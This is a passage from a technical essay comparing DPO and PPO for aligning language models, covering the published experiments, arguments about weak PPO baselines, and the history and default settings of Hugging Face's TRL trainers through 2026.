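The movie-review prompts were 2 to 8 tokens long, the same range that TRL's notebook lists. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts and used the classifier to label the more positive one in every possible pair, which gave 150,000 comparisons. They trained PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12, trained DPO with four values of $\beta$, and measured reward and drift every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of drift, even compared with PPO runs that used the classifier's score directly.

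Those runs involved no preference learning, so their shortfall must come from the optimization. Ziegler and colleagues had also found that PPO fell short of the ideal policy, but longer training closed most of that gap. Rafailov and colleagues say they trained to convergence, so too little training is a less likely explanation here.

The difference was smaller on Reddit posts, where GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. Both used a sampling temperature of 0 (always choosing the most likely token), which was PPO's best setting. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's win rate was 36% and PPO's was 26% at temperature 0.

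People who compared the two directly also preferred DPO at a temperature of 0.25 to PPO at 0 in 58% of 272 responses, with a margin of error of about six points. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when the prompt asked for concise summaries, but only 47% when it didn't. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 65% of the time, so it was about as good a judge as another person. Still, 54% is only four points above an even split, which is a small margin when the wording of the prompt can reverse GPT-4's preference.

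### Was the PPO baseline weak?

The human study is one reason to think so. People preferred the SFT model to the PPO policy 43% of the time, so they preferred PPO at most 57% of the time. CarperAI's annotators had preferred PPO to SFT more than 70% of the time at a similar model size. The 43% comes from only 122 responses, but PPO's win rate would stay below 70% even with a nine-point margin of error. The studies used different SFT models, judges and sampling settings, so the gap suggests a fault but doesn't prove one.

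The dialogue experiment looks worse because it has no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues took a PPO policy from trlX's examples but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B, a model less than half the policy's size. Instead of training a better PPO policy, they sampled 128 answers from their SFT model, kept the one with the highest reward and used it as a rough stand-in for PPO.

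*Direct Preference Optimization* compared DPO with an improved version of off-the-shelf PPO. It reports barely any tuning of DPO, though it set $\beta$ to 0.5 for summaries, five times its default. But the PPO in this comparison was what outside researchers could assemble in early 2023, which may have been well short of what PPO can do.

### The case for PPO

Xu, Fu and colleagues argued in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that PPO had performed poorly in academic comparisons because researchers had left out important parts of it. They built their version on DeepSpeed-Chat, a different training library, and tested it on dialogue and programming instead of movie reviews or Reddit posts.

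They begin with a weakness in DPO's loss. Suppose a model can give three answers and people have compared only the first two, preferring the first:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimizes DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. Once the rejected answer's probability reaches zero, the loss is at its minimum, even if most of the probability has gone to an answer nobody judged. PPO can't produce this result if the reference model gives the unjudged answer zero probability, because the KL penalty would be infinite. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the effect is milder in practice. In a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one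 answer outside the comparison data from 0.11 to 0.23.

Xu and colleagues then added three changes to PPO, one after another. They normalized the advantages, increased the batch size from 64, and let the reference model slowly follow the policy instead of staying frozen:

| Training | Dialogue reward | Introductory coding problems solved | Competition coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
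| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Plus advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| Plus larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Plus a moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

The dialogue score comes from a separate reward model not used in training, and the coding scores allow five attempts per problem. On the coding problems, basic PPO did much worse than no PPO, while PPO with the three changes did clearly better than no PPO. This supports the claim that a careless implementation can make PPO look bad.

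On dialogue, which is closer to the libraries' original tasks, basic PPO already achieved about 94% of the total gain. It also beat DPO's score of 0.611, so the three changes can't explain PPO's win there. Some of the changes were also already present in earlier work. trlX normalized advantages, and the modified PPO in the DPO paper used batches of 1,024, so small batches are unlikely to be what held PPO back in that paper.

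With all three changes, GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue answers 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. PPO won 58% of the comparisons that weren't ties, the same share that DPO had won against PPO when people judged Reddit summaries. The two results can both be right, since the tasks, models and judges all differ.

PPO's lead was much larger in programming. On CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, PPO raised the share solved from the SFT model's 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO produced meaningless code and solved none. PPO's reward came from running the programs on test cases, so this experiment involved no human preferences. Better settings or data might have prevented DPO's score of zero, so that result is as suspect as a PPO baseline that can't beat an untrained model.

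Xu and colleagues claim that PPO beat the other methods in every case, but their tables include exceptions. A 7B coding model solved 29.4% of introductory problems after PPO and 30.0% after SFT. In a safety experiment with the first Llama model, a version of DPO that repeatedly collected new comparisons produced safe answers 100% of the time, compared with 98.6% for PPO, although PPO's answers were more helpful.

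### Does it matter if PPO wins only after tuning?

Rafailov and colleagues say DPO matches or beats PPO "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". If so, a small team might reasonably choose DPO even if an expert could get better results with PPO. PPO also takes a lot of memory and compute. According to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, it typically needs three or four models in GPU memory and has to generate new text throughout training.

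DPO can also need careful preparation, mostly of its data. In safety experiments by Xu and colleagues with Llama 2 7B, DPO initially gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without either step. DPO did well on Reddit summaries even though CarperAI's SFT model hadn't written the summaries in OpenAI's comparisons, so a mismatch between the starting model and the comparison data isn't always harmful.

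Tuning PPO also takes less work if later users can copy the settings. *N+* used one learning rate throughout, without a search, and PPO's results still improved with model size, although two runs at 1B collapsed. But PPO still trailed simpler reinforcement-learning algorithms after Spangher and colleagues searched for good settings, so good settings may not be enough to make it the best choice.

The *N+* researchers also trained DPO on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. A DPO policy contains an implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which can predict which of two summaries a labeler preferred. At all three model sizes and with all four seeds, this implied reward was less accurate on the validation pairs than an ordinary reward model trained on the same data in the same order. The researchers suggest that DPO's task is harder because it must change many token probabilities to express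 a preference that a reward model can express with one number. This test measures prediction accuracy rather than summary quality, but it shows that the two methods can learn different things from identical comparisons.

### TRL's second PPO trainer

The rebuilding work also changed TRL's PPO trainer. In version 0.9.4, it still followed the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues, according to Hugging Face's *Trainer* documentation. A rewritten trainer was first called PPOv2, and its documentation page, Hugging Face's *PPOv2 Trainer*, also cites OpenAI's 2020 paper and both later reproduction papers. The rewritten trainer is now called PPOTrainer, and Hugging Face says it is based on the *N+* paper.

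The old trainer took a language model with a value head and could share layers between the policy and the reference model. The new one takes a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, so the value function no longer has to share the policy's network. This brings TRL closer to OpenAI's 2020 design but makes it somewhat less flexible, because the new trainer expects a reward model, whereas von Werra's first version accepted a reward from any source.

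To test it, Hugging Face trained a 1B Pythia policy to summarize Reddit posts, using the SFT and reward models from the *N+* paper. The run lasted one million episodes at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, preferred the PPO policy's summaries 64.7% of the time and the SFT model's 33.0% of the time. Hugging Face doesn't name the opponent, but the two figures don't add up to 100%, so they are probably separate win rates against the reference summaries. In that case, the Bradley–Terry model gives PPO an expected win rate over SFT of

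$$\frac{0.647/0.353}{0.647/0.353 + 0.330/0.670} \approx 79\%$$

This is much better evidence than TRL's movie-review curve, because the judge was not the model that supplied the reward. But it comes from only one run, at the model size where two of the four *N+* runs had collapsed. And because Hugging Face reused the earlier SFT and reward models, the run tests only the PPO stage.

In its debugging advice, Hugging Face calls the reward after the KL penalty the "ultimate objective" and says it should keep rising if training is working. The two *N+* runs that collapsed would have passed this test, so reading the sample summaries that the trainer logs is a better check.

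### Which early settings survive?

Several numbers from the first version of TRL are still defaults:

| Setting | TRL 0.1.1 | *N+* paper | Current TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Policy clip and value clip | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value-loss weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advantage parameter λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
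| KL coefficient | 0.2, then adaptive | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Value function | Head on the policy | Separate network | Separate network |

The surviving values largely come from OpenAI, as do the new KL coefficient and separate value network, since both match OpenAI's 2020 work. The adaptive KL controller and its target of 6 are gone.

TRL doesn't copy the *N+* settings exactly. Adam's epsilon is 10⁻⁸ by default in TRL and 10⁻⁵ in the *N+* paper, and Hugging Face's command for the Reddit run keeps TRL's default. For a weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁵, TRL's first update is therefore almost the full learning rate instead of half. Even this larger update is small because TRL's learning rate is low.

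Two of the newer safeguards are optional. Users have to turn on the penalty for summaries that never end. They can also choose a different estimate of the KL divergence, called k3:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

Unlike the plain log ratio, k3 can't be negative for any token, so the KL penalty can't turn into a bonus. If the generator picks a token with probability 0.01 under the policy and 0.90 under the reference model, the log ratio is −4.5, while k3 is 84.5. The plain log ratio remains the default.

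### The three libraries in 2026

Hugging Face released version 1.0 of TRL on March 31, 2026. Its announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), reports three million downloads a month and more than 75 training methods. The stable part of the library includes trainers for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, DPO, and the reinforcement-learning methods GRPO and RLOO, but not PPO. Hugging Face's list of trainers still marked PPOTrainer as experimental in June 2026, and TRL's page on PyPI, the site that distributes Python packages, carries a warning that anything in the library's experimental section may change or disappear in any release.

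TRL began as a PPO library, but PPO is now outside its stable section. Hugging Face says a method's place in that section depends on how many people use it relative to the work of maintaining it. It says DPO made the reward and value models optional, and attention then moved to methods such as GRPO, which often take their rewards from automatic checks of math or code. Hugging Face doesn't name PPO among the candidates for promotion. But other libraries in its comparison, including OpenRLHF and veRL, have their own PPO trainers, and LLaMA-Factory uses TRL's.

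trlX appears to be dormant. A software index in June 2026 showed no new code in its repository for more than two years. These indexes can be out of date, however. In July 2026, one listed the last change to Hugging Face's TRL as 11 months old, although version 1.0 had come out that March. Neither trlX nor RL4LMs appears among the nine libraries that Hugging Face compares in its announcement.

RL4LMs has had more influence through its paper than through its code. Rafailov and colleagues cite the paper for its variant of PPO, and Xu and colleagues cite it as earlier work on PPO's implementation details. TRL's list of six online trainers does not include NLPO, the algorithm that RL4LMs introduced.
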